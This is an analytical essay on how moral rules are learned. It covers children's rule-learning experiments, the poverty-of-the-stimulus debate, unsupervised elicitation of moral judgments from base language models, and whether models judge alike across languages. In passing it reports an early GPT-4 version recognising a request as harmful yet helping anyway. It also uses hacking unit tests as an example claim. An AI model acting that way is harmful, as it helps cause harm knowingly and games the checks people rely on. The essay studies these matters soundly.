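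In a first study to test this, some participants learned three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, and others learned three rules that forbade only producing one. The first group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In a second study, three such rules had more effect than one. In a third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. People clearly revise their expectations about rules in light of other rules. This makes an innate preference less necessary to explain their original expectation, because the same process, running since childhood, would produce it. It doesn't show that they learned that expectation, since an innate preference could be adjustable too.

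Partington and colleagues tested the formula more directly, but on the different question of whether a rule covers everyone or only one group. They showed 480 adults an island with two kinds of inhabitant, Hibbles and Glerks, some of whom wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group, each time with the words "This is against the rule". Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The smaller the first group, the less likely it is that all four violations would come from it by chance.

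| First group's share of the island | Evidence for a rule about that group only | Probability that the rule covers everyone, for a learner with no initial preference | Adults' judgments that applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

Adults' judgments moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the formula requires. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out favouring rules that cover everyone, but that can't be the whole explanation. If we treat the percentages as degrees of belief, a learner would need initial odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of such a rule to match the first row, but only about 2 to 1 to match the last. The participants evidently noticed the statistics but did not weigh them as an ideal learner would.

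The results for children matter more for the dispute about innateness. Among 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the first group in 33% of usable trials when that group was a small minority, and in 18% when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 8% and 15%, so their judgments did not show the predicted sensitivity to the group's relative size, though the rules they stated in their own words did. The experiment supports the claim that people can learn the scope of a rule from a few examples, but it gives little reason to think that children of about three, the age in nativists' examples, learn it this way.

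### What the learner starts with

The size principle works only with a limited set of candidate rules. If a learner gave equal weight to every logically possible rule, the smallest one consistent with the evidence would forbid only the exact acts already observed. Such a rule would be "a hypothesis that calls for no generalization at all", a phrase Partington and colleagues quote from earlier work on word learning. In their experiment, the two labelled groups made the candidates obvious. But the girl with the toys has to think of "putting" and "leaving" as possible boundaries herself, and ignore others such as "on Tuesdays".

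To do so, she must already have the concepts of an agent, a cause and an intention, and some idea of what it means for an act to be wrong. Nichols's account does not explain where these concepts come from. The first three are not specifically moral, even if they are innate, because they are part of understanding any action. The concept of wrongness is harder to account for in this way. The experimenters supplied it by announcing that an act was against the rule. Prinz's emotional training is another possible source, and his account fits quite well with Nichols's, since Prinz's explains why children care about a rule and Nichols's explains what they take it to cover.

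Nativists can also object that the rules in these experiments are far too simple. Moral knowledge includes self-defence, duress, honest mistakes and unreasonable risks, and these exceptions interact. Explaining how a child might learn one boundary does not show that children could learn the whole system this way, which nativists consider unlikely rather than logically impossible. May is more sympathetic but raises a related problem. Many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A learner could acquire rules against them if adults gave the right examples, but the theory should then explain these broad rules as carefully as narrow ones.

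*Learning social rules* points out that people ask what a rule is for, which the statistical account leaves out. If the girl realises that the rule about toys exists to stop people falling, she can work out that she should pick up her brother's toys too, even without an example. Only somebody old enough to think about purposes can do this, so it explains how adults extend their rules better than it explains what small children know.

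### The dispute over grammar

Language models entered this debate through linguistics. Chomsky's standard example was how English speakers form questions. "The man who is tall is happy" becomes "Is the man who is tall happy?", so a child must learn to move the "is" of the main clause rather than the first "is" in the sentence. Chomsky claimed that a person might go through life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is correct.

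King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, recounts attempts to estimate how often children hear the sentences they would need to learn a syntactic rule. Using back issues of the Wall Street Journal, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz estimated that a child would hear about 7,500 such sentences by the age of three, or seven a day. Critics objected that parents don't talk like the Wall Street Journal. An estimate based on more ordinary English, including conversations with children, was one sentence every ten days. Other researchers then built statistical models that could learn the rule from that little evidence. Chomsky and his colleagues replied that the example was only meant to illustrate the argument for the public, and that deeper properties of syntax still could not be learned this way. Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus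 Argument*, observe that linguists widely accept the argument, while many philosophers resist it.

In 2023, Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models refute central claims of Chomsky's tradition because they acquire fluent grammar without innate grammatical principles. Chomsky's defenders replied that these models learn from far more language than any child could hear. King cites estimates that a child encounters about 10 million tokens a year, while a language model is trained on about 300 billion. A child would need about 30,000 years to hear that many, and developers have since trained models on trillions. King adds that children connect words to what they see and touch, and concludes that how language models learn is irrelevant to how humans do.

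That conclusion is a little too strong. A language model that acquires a rule is a counterexample to the claim that no general learner could acquire it from examples alone, however much text the model was trained on. But it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a child's evidence is insufficient, which is the one nativists need. Some philosophers argue, contrary to Piantadosi, that networks support nativism because they need built-in biases to learn at all. But empiricists accept innate biases too, as King points out, and a network's built-in biases have nothing to do with morality.

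### What language models add to the moral debate

A similar argument applies to morality. If a language model learns to distinguish means from side effects, then at least one learner without innate moral principles can learn the distinction from text. The third step of the moral argument would then be false if it meant that general learning could never find the distinction. It could still be true if it meant only that general learning could not find it in the 30 million words a three-year-old has heard, few of them about ethics.

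A corpus of English contains many examples of grammar in use but relatively little explanation of it, whereas people often explain and defend their moral judgments. A web-scale corpus includes legal textbooks, advice columns and many essays on trolley problems, some of which state the principle of double effect outright. Young children get far less explanation and often hear only prohibitions such as "don't!"

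Language models are trained on text written by people who already have a morality. A model can learn a moral grammar from that text whether the writers were born with the grammar or learned it, so the model's success doesn't help us choose between nativism and empiricism. Children also learn from people who already have a morality, but they encounter far fewer words than a model does, and they encounter them along with shouting, tears and being hit, which a model trained only on text doesn't experience.

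*Do we have a unified moral faculty?* (Fu, 2023) explicitly argues from machines to humans. Fu denies both that morality is innate and that people learn it in the Bayesian way Nichols proposes. In the final chapter, Fu tested the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT against Sripada and Stich's account of how people acquire and apply norms. ChatGPT recognised a standard trolley problem and identified a case of plagiarism as dishonest. When Fu disguised a question about sharing out sweets at a kindergarten as a trolley problem, ChatGPT gave advice about treating the children fairly and did not mistake the question for a dilemma about lives. Fu concluded that ChatGPT engages in moral cognition and that this counts against a domain-specific moral faculty in humans.

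The first conclusion is reasonable if moral cognition means processing norms in these ways. The second assumes that humans process norms as ChatGPT does, which Fu declines to assume elsewhere in the chapter. ChatGPT is also a poor test of what text alone can teach, because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback. Fu notes that an earlier version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, recognised that a request was harmful but helped anyway. Fu infers that moral cognition needs human feedback as well as text. But the earlier model may already have had the relevant knowledge, and the later training may have changed only how the model used it.

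### A test with a child's evidence

May suggests a better comparison in passing. If AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this might be evidence against Nichols. Linguists already make a similar comparison for grammar. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits language models' training data to 100 million words, about ten years of listening at the rate King cites. Its benchmarks mostly test grammar and general language understanding.

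A moral version would need the right kind and amount of text. Most of it should be speech to and around children, and none should be law, philosophy or discussion of trolley problems. To match a three-year-old, a model should see no more than about 30 million words. Rival rules should give different verdicts on the test cases, such as a child who walks past someone else's toys, and the wording should not hint at the answer. Researchers would also need to test children of the same age on the same cases, because a model's results can't refute a claim about what children know unless someone has shown that they know it.

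If a language model passed, it would be hard to argue that general learning cannot acquire that rule from the evidence available to a child. Failure would be less informative than May's remark implies, because children learn from facial expressions and consequences as well as words, and may be better general learners than a small network.

The same method could test the nativist prediction that some moral codes are hard to learn. Researchers could rewrite the scoldings in the corpus so that adults blame children for harms they allow but never for harms they do. A network with no moral bias should learn this code about as easily as the usual one. Nobody could raise a child under such a code, but psychologists could teach children a few invented rules of each kind and compare how quickly they learn them. Ayars and Nichols have shown that three unusual rules are enough to make participants expect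 another. This is weak evidence that human learners are flexible about the boundary between doing and allowing, though learning a code that reversed the usual one would be a much harder test.

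## Drawing moral judgments out of base models without human labels

Developers train base models on text that contains far more moral judgment than any child hears, so it would be surprising if the models learned nothing from it. But the first large test, part of the Delphi project, seemed to show that they learned very little. In that project, researchers trained a language model on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations.

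### Delphi and the case for teaching

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built a collection of judgments called the Commonsense Norm Bank from four existing datasets. They used templates to turn part of it into statements to accept or reject. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement that it is rude to do so. Other items describe a situation and add context that may change the verdict. Delphi handled many such changes well. It answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

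On new items from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the human label 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues concluded that such models "only implicitly learn minimal knowledge about human morality" from ordinary training and need explicit teaching. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about GPT-4, which scored 79.5% even after extensive post-training.

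Critics doubted that the Norm Bank was a collection of moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's answers included medical advice (drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad") and a religious rule (Mormons should not drink coffee). The Delphi team replied in 2025 that they had included social norms deliberately, because some psychologists deny that there is a coherent line between moral rules and conventions. That is reasonable, but it means that a high score on the Norm Bank shows a grasp of social approval in general.

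### When a poor answer comes from a poor prompt

GPT-3's 60.2% depended heavily on how the researchers extracted its answers. They added a description of each possible verdict to the situation and took the verdict that produced the most probable text as the model's choice. But a base model may assign a sentence a high probability because its wording is common, whether or not it is true. On the Norm Bank's descriptions of situations, this procedure scored 52.3% at separating bad acts from the rest, while always giving the most common verdict would have scored 66.1%.

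GPT-3 did much better when the prompt included solved examples and the model could write its own verdict. It scored 75.2% with three examples and 82.8% with 30, with no change to its weights. Thirty verdicts are hardly enough to teach a model everyday morality, so most of the improvement probably came from making the task clear. Delphi's training results also support this explanation. A version trained on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, reached 86.9%, and training on the rest added only about six points.

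A stray space at the end of a prompt can change a model's answer even though its knowledge stays the same. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give the example of a model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "1300KM from Spain" when a space is added at the end. Tokens for English words usually include the space before the word, so a separate space in the training text mostly comes before a number.

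A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the prompt fails to bring it out. If a change that supplies no moral information raises the score, the original prompt must have caused at least part of the low score.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that uses no human labels. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, takes a list of claims and searches for the set of true and false labels that fits together best according to the base model. It works as follows:

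1. The algorithm picks a few claims, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another claim, shows the model the claims labelled so far, and gives the new claim whichever label the model finds more probable. It can also return to a claim it has already labelled.
3. If two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keeps the best one.
4. It scores the whole set and decides whether to keep the change.
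5. When the search is over, researchers fine-tune the base model on the labels, or put them in a prompt as examples.

The score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D),

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, P is the base model's probability, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues call the first part mutual predictability. It is high when someone who covered up any one label could guess it from the rest.

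The search uses simulated annealing to decide which changes to keep. It always keeps a change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Early mistakes are therefore easy to undo. When the researchers deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately.

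### Four moral claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means getting broken code to pass.) Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and claims 3 and 4 cannot both be true either. This table uses invented probabilities to show how the arithmetic works, with α set to 1.

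| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of the logarithms | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The last row is the easiest to predict, because a fourth "true" is likely after three, and only the contradictions count against it. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, which would give the last row a score of −12.3 and the first row −21.1, so the penalty alone would not be enough to rule the last row out. This is why the algorithm also repairs contradictions in step 3. Without any consistency check, the search on one of their datasets almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

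The first two rows, which matter most for morality, are exact opposites and equally consistent, so consistency alone doesn't favor either. The first scores higher only because the base model assigns a higher probability to people calling honesty harmless. The moral content of the result comes from the model's training text, and a model trained on text that praised lying might well produce the second row. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's probabilities already approximate the process that generated the data well.

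In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on ICM labels scored 77.0% at checking school mathematics, about the same as the 78.1% scored by models fine-tuned on correct labels. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, models fine-tuned on ICM labels scored 68.0%, and those fine-tuned on labels from individual human annotators scored 65.5%.

### Results on moral benchmarks

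Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM directly to moral judgment. They used the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B, where the number before the B is the number of weights in billions. Because ICM takes a lot of computation, they tested it on samples of the benchmarks.

On 2,024 statements from the Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", ICM labels were at least 81% accurate in all four models. Asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance and Llama-3.1-70B scored about 75%. ICM also did better than the chat versions of the same models, even when they were given many human-labelled examples. Fine-tuning on ICM labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. However, Alizadeh and colleagues describe the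 human-label baseline as starting from chat models, so the two differed in more than their labels.

Their second benchmark was ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short scenarios that Dan Hendrycks and others published in 2021. Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 items from each of four of its five parts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the gains varied.

| Part of ETHICS | Example of a claim to judge | Asked directly | With ICM |
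|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat was clearly wrong | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology | Not being in the mood is a reasonable excuse for not preparing for a meeting | about 58% | about 80% |
| Justice | Someone who cleans her boss's house daily deserves a new car from her | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | One afternoon with a younger brother was more pleasant than another | 52% | 60% |

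Mistral-7B's score rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences across many people. Their own example does not fit this explanation well. It asks whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek was better when it made a brother giggle or when it tired him enough to nap. The prompt also asks which statement is "more useful" and then has the model judge which is "more pleasant".

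The Delphi team's results make the explanation even less likely. They fine-tuned T5-11B, the text model underlying Delphi, on 100 labelled examples from each part of ETHICS. It then ranked 82.8% of the utilitarian pairs correctly but got only 69.9% of the commonsense items right, whereas ICM did better on the commonsense items. The models and procedures differed, but if 100 labels are enough for good utilitarian comparisons, ICM's difficulty may be in working out which comparison the labels are meant to express.

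The third test used 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Alizadeh and colleagues counted a bias error when a model failed to affirm a group's right. Base models made such errors in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

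Some of these errors may not be prejudice. A model that denies that people in a dictatorship have a certain right could be describing the law there accurately, and all the models made fewer errors when the statements said that people "should have" the right. ICM also has an advantage on this test that has little to do with fairness, because the correct answer for a given right is the same for all 213 groups and a search for mutually predictable labels favours uniform answers.

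Finally, the researchers used ICM to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during further training. They generated labels for 4,000 examples, trained a first reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples. The final reward model judged Norm Bank items with 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. In direct comparisons, a chatbot trained with the ICM reward model beat one trained with the human-label reward model 71.7% of the time. A win rate depends on the judge as well as the answers, so the accuracy figures are better evidence of what the base model had learned.

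### How much the search contributes

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities that ICM can activate. This conclusion does not depend on ICM being a particularly good algorithm, which matters because Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing Wen and colleagues' results. When they used the original code to label 256 preference comparisons, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. The method is meant for cases where nobody has the answers, so a user would not know when to stop it. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with a stray space, and that the consistency rule for one dataset revealed information about the correct labels.

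They then tried much simpler methods on Wen and colleagues' datasets. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking directly and giving many correctly labelled examples. A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. Bootstrapping combined with a consistency check closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

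Random labels carry no information about which answers are correct, so these results strengthen the case that the base model already had much of the relevant knowledge. In the moral experiments, Alizadeh and colleagues did not test the base models with a few randomly labelled examples, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to 86% came from ICM's search for coherence and how much from showing the model what the task looked like.

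Elicitation also seems to have a limit. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about ten points. Their unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to near chance. They suggest that the larger sets of correct labels taught the models something new. They did not test ICM itself on the larger sets, and none of their datasets was a moral benchmark, though one concerned helpful and harmless answers.

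### Whether the answers were in the training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training text includes questions it is later tested on, perhaps with the answers. ETHICS and the Norm Bank have been public since 2021 or earlier, and the longer stories in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. A base model could have been trained on the test items, the original threads, or both.

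Wen and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely to explain the results on their own datasets, partly because the base models scored near chance when asked directly, and partly because they had changed the format of the questions. Neither argument is strong. ICM is based on the premise that a model can contain knowledge that direct questions fail to bring out, which could include memorised answers. Their best evidence is that ICM also worked on private data for training an assistant, which was not in the model's pretraining text, but the moral benchmarks could have been.

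The result would still have some value if the model had memorised benchmark items, since a model that had read thousands of verdicts might well have generalised from them. But the benchmark score can't distinguish memorisation from generalisation. To check for memorisation, researchers could write new items after a model's training data was collected, or edit old ones so that the verdict flips. They could also search for the benchmark items in the training data of OLMo2-13B, which its developers have released.

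### Which concept the method finds

ICM finds only concepts that are salient, meaning prominent in the model's processing of the material. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. This failure serves as a control because it shows that ICM cannot produce correct labels for a standard that isn't salient to the model. ICM's success on moral benchmarks therefore suggests that the models represent something close to the benchmarks' standard.

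The feature that an unsupervised method finds may not be wrongness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrapping and several kinds of probe, though not ICM, on data with two competing features. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The accuracy of most methods also fell by more than ten points when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem.

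The most obvious alternative explanation for a model's success on moral data is that it responds to unpleasantness rather than wrongness. Feeding a dog expired meat is both unpleasant and wrong, so a model that responded only to unpleasantness would still label it correctly. Better test cases would separate the two, such as telling a friend that her father has died, which is unpleasant but right, or flattering a lonely widower out of his savings, which is wrong but may be pleasant for everyone until he discovers the loss. The ETHICS dataset does include slightly edited versions of scenarios and exclude items with easy cues, which makes it less likely that a crude association explains the whole result.

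Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with contested political claims. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but all the unsupervised methods were about equally confident in both. ETHICS could not have revealed this weakness, because its creators discarded items their annotators disagreed on. A method could score well on ETHICS and still give firm verdicts on questions that divide people, and there would be no correct labels to check those verdicts against.

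### Whose judgments the labels record

English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom wrote and checked most of ETHICS. The Norm Bank's judgments come mainly from educated white Americans. High accuracy on these benchmarks therefore shows that a base model can reproduce the judgments of these groups, which are also well represented on the English-language web.

The same model can reproduce other populations' views too. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran ICM with a description of a group, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party, to predict which survey answers that group would give. They then gave these labels to a chat model as examples. On questions about national opinion, the chat model predicted 71.7% of majority answers correctly with ICM labels and 71.2% with real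 survey answers. Its accuracy was about eight points lower with labels that were equally accurate but less coherent, so the labels' coherence mattered as well as their accuracy.

Predictions for Turkey and Jordan improved a lot, those for Nigeria and Russia did not improve significantly, and those for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text contains too little about some groups. Their smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM than without it on three of four datasets, which suggests that weaker models may not have enough structure to draw out.

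These surveys cover more than morality, but they make it hard to attribute a single set of moral values to a base model. The model seems to have learned many people's opinions and some of the ways each group's opinions are connected. When a prompt names no group, as in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments, ICM presumably settles on whichever viewpoint the wording of the questions makes most probable.

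### From correct verdicts to moral rules

ICM measures only whether the model can guess some labels from others, which doesn't require a system of moral principles. A model could do this by comparing new cases with old ones, much as in Prinz's prototype account. The logical constraints are very simple, and none involves intention, consent or the difference between a means and a side effect. Even 96% accuracy on commonsense morality therefore does not show that the model has a moral grammar.

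ICM could still help researchers look for one. They could run it on matched cases of harm as a means and harm as a side effect. If its labels followed the distinction, a base model would have drawn it without human labels.

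## Whether models judge alike in different languages

Matched cases in a single language are not enough to fully determine whether a model is responding to a moral distinction or to patterns of wording. Translation is a stricter test because it replaces nearly every word of a story but keeps the agents, intentions and results the same. If a model judges a story the same way in Hindi as in English, the particular words are unlikely to explain the judgment.

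### What agreement and disagreement could mean

If a model has a moral structure that does not depend on language, it should judge the same acts wrong in every language it can use. Its unusual judgments should also carry over, so if it rates disloyalty to friends unusually harshly in English, it should do the same in Japanese. It could still be stricter overall in one language than in another.

A bolder prediction is that models trained separately, each on a different language, would develop the same moral structure. Testing this would be the closest counterpart to the cross-cultural studies of people.

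Agreement between languages could have at least three other causes. Developers train most large models mainly on English text, so a model may learn its morality from English and merely express it in Hindi. Developers also post-train the model to behave as one consistent assistant, which could make its answers uniform even if the base model's answers were not. Researchers usually write their test cases in one language and translate them, so every version describes the same culture's problems in much the same terms. Researchers could check these explanations by testing models trained on only one language, testing base models, and using dilemmas written by native speakers.

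Disagreement between languages is just as ambiguous, because a model may have a weak command of one of them. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave chat models dilemmas about a self-driving car in ten languages. Each session contained 13 dilemmas and was unusable if the model failed to answer any of them properly. In English 1% of sessions were unusable, compared with 30% in Korean and 38% in Arabic. One model's safety filter blocked many of the Arabic prompts, and in Korean and Chinese the models often replied with the wrong characters instead of "1" or "2". A careless scoring method could wrongly count these failures as moral views.

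*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), the study with the most languages, tested 19 models on trolley dilemmas in 107 languages and compared their choices with about 40 million human decisions. It found no general disadvantage for less common languages. For most models, the distance between the model's preferences and people's had almost no correlation with how many people speak the language. The choices did vary with the language, however. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, always saved humans over pets in most languages, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino.

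This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models furthest from human preferences tended to have extreme preferences, such as a very strong tendency to save the young. A model that half understood a question and answered almost at random could therefore end up closer to the human average than one that understood it perfectly.

### The same model in six languages

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They gave eight current models up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, and scored how strongly each model condemned the act in each story. The same model's scores in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models' scores in the same language.

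Both figures are high partly because many of the stories are easy, and every model condemns the clear violations and excuses the harmless acts. To find what was distinctive about each model, Huang and colleagues took each score and subtracted the average that all eight models gave that story in that language, then the model's own average severity. This left 48 profiles, one for each combination of model and language. For 39 of them, the most similar other profile came from the same model in another language, whereas picking at random would produce about five such matches.

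The result counts against the idea that a model holds a separate morality for each language it has learned. If it did, the profiles of two models answering in Japanese should be more alike than a single model's profiles in Japanese and French. But the result does not support the stronger prediction that all models share a structure, because the profiles record only how models differ. Those differences could come from each developer's choice of training text or from post-training. The match was also weaker, at 15 cases out of 48, when the models answered in free sentences instead of choosing between two statements. Free answers were more often all-or-nothing, which may have hidden finer differences between the models.

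Some apparent moral disagreement between languages comes only from grammar. In reply to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", an English "yes" usually means that it was wrong. In Japanese, "yes" in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative, so it would mean that what Finn did was not wrong. Huang and colleagues asked models to begin with "yes" or "no" and finish the sentence. They scored the first word by a fixed rule and had another model interpret the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in about 3% of replies to plain questions but in 31% of replies to negative ones. When they conflicted, the reading of the whole sentence was nearly always more accurate, so scoring only the first word would have shown many moral differences that did not exist.

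### English and Hindi scores on native dilemmas

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found less agreement across languages in *One Model, Many Morals*, which they later revised with newer models. They tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, using some translated material, including the ETHICS benchmark. On the benchmarks that came from English, models gave different verdicts in English and Spanish on 18% of items, and in English and Chinese on 21%.

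Translation cannot explain the results on another of their benchmarks, UniMoral, because its creators collected the dilemmas and the human judgments separately in each language. Models are scored by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model gives each answer in the cases where it is correct and not in others. Random guessing between two answers scores about 0.5.

| Language | Average of 13 models | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-27B |
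|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Farid and colleagues take the averages as evidence that models judge differently in different languages, and usually match people best in English. In Hindi, though, most models may have scored badly because they gave the same answer regardless of the question. Eleven of the 13 scored between 0.13 and 0.35, which is worse than guessing. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33 if the two answers were equally common, and less if it always chose the rarer one. The other two models, both from the Llama family, scored 0.70 and 0.79, about the same as in English.

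Poor Hindi doesn't fully explain the low Hindi scores either. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 0.34 on the native Hindi dilemmas but 0.89 on a Hindi translation of the commonsense part of ETHICS, so it can evidently read the language. Most of the models probably had trouble with how this test asked for an answer. The Spanish, Chinese and Russian scores are better evidence of a real gap, though each language's set has only 194 dilemmas and some sets may be harder than others.

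An example from Farid and colleagues shows how a model's misunderstanding can look like a moral disagreement. In it, someone stops exercising with their trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. In English and Chinese, the model accepted this explanation as reasonable because an exhausted trainer needs rest. In Arabic, it rejected the explanation because the trainer could no longer train people effectively. In Russian, it accepted the explanation, but on the grounds that the trainer might be inefficient. The Arabic and Russian answers rest on much the same misreading, although only the Russian verdict counts as correct.

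Farid and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning across languages. They had Llama-3.3-70B rate how far each explanation from Qwen3.5-27B, their best model overall, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences, had the largest share in five of the six languages, between 38% and 56%. In Hindi, deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, had the largest share. They conclude that the models' reasoning is more alike across languages than their verdicts are.

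That may be true, but the evidence comes from one post-trained model, and some of the prompts named an ethical theory. One Hindi prompt told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. An explanation written after such an instruction is weak evidence of how the model would reason without one. Shared post-training would also explain the similar style across languages.

### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

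When a model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese, it may have understood the story differently or reasoned about it differently. The usual test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it changes the language of the story and the language of the reasoning together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varies them separately.

In one of Li and colleagues' cases, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has been with for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The researchers presented the story in English or Chinese and told the model to write out its reasoning in one language or the other, giving four combinations.

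| | Model reasons in English | Model reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | Condemns the parents | Supports the parents |
| Story in Chinese | Condemns the parents | Supports the parents |

Here the verdict depends entirely on the language of the reasoning. To measure the effect over many stories, let Y(s, r) be the percentage of people a model condemns when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effect of the reasoning language is the average of two differences:

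½ ( |Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)| ).

The effect of the story's language is calculated the same way, with story and reasoning swapped. In an invented example, a model condemns 45% of people when everything is in English, 37% when only the reasoning is in Chinese, 42% when only the story is in Chinese, and 36% when everything is in Chinese. The effect is then 7 percentage points for the reasoning language and 2 for the story's language.

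Li and colleagues tested nine models on 847 dilemmas from Reddit, with the story and the reasoning each in English or Chinese. Changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of condemnation by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. The figures were nearly the same for 1,048 dilemmas of Chinese origin. Most models were more lenient when everything was in Chinese than when everything was in English.

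The two-to-one ratio describes net shifts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If translating the stories turned 50 acquittals into condemnations and 50 condemnations into acquittals, the overall rate would stay the same. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, it reversed more in seven of the nine models. Translating the story changed verdicts in both directions, while reasoning in Chinese mostly pushed them in one.

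To see whether models also changed their priorities, Li and colleagues estimated how much each moral foundation contributed to a model's verdicts in each of the four combinations. The models became more or less severe, but the foundations' order of importance stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. A shared structure with a movable threshold would produce this pattern, which is the best evidence so far for such a structure. The paternity case is an exception, since the model appealed to equality in English and to loyalty in Chinese.

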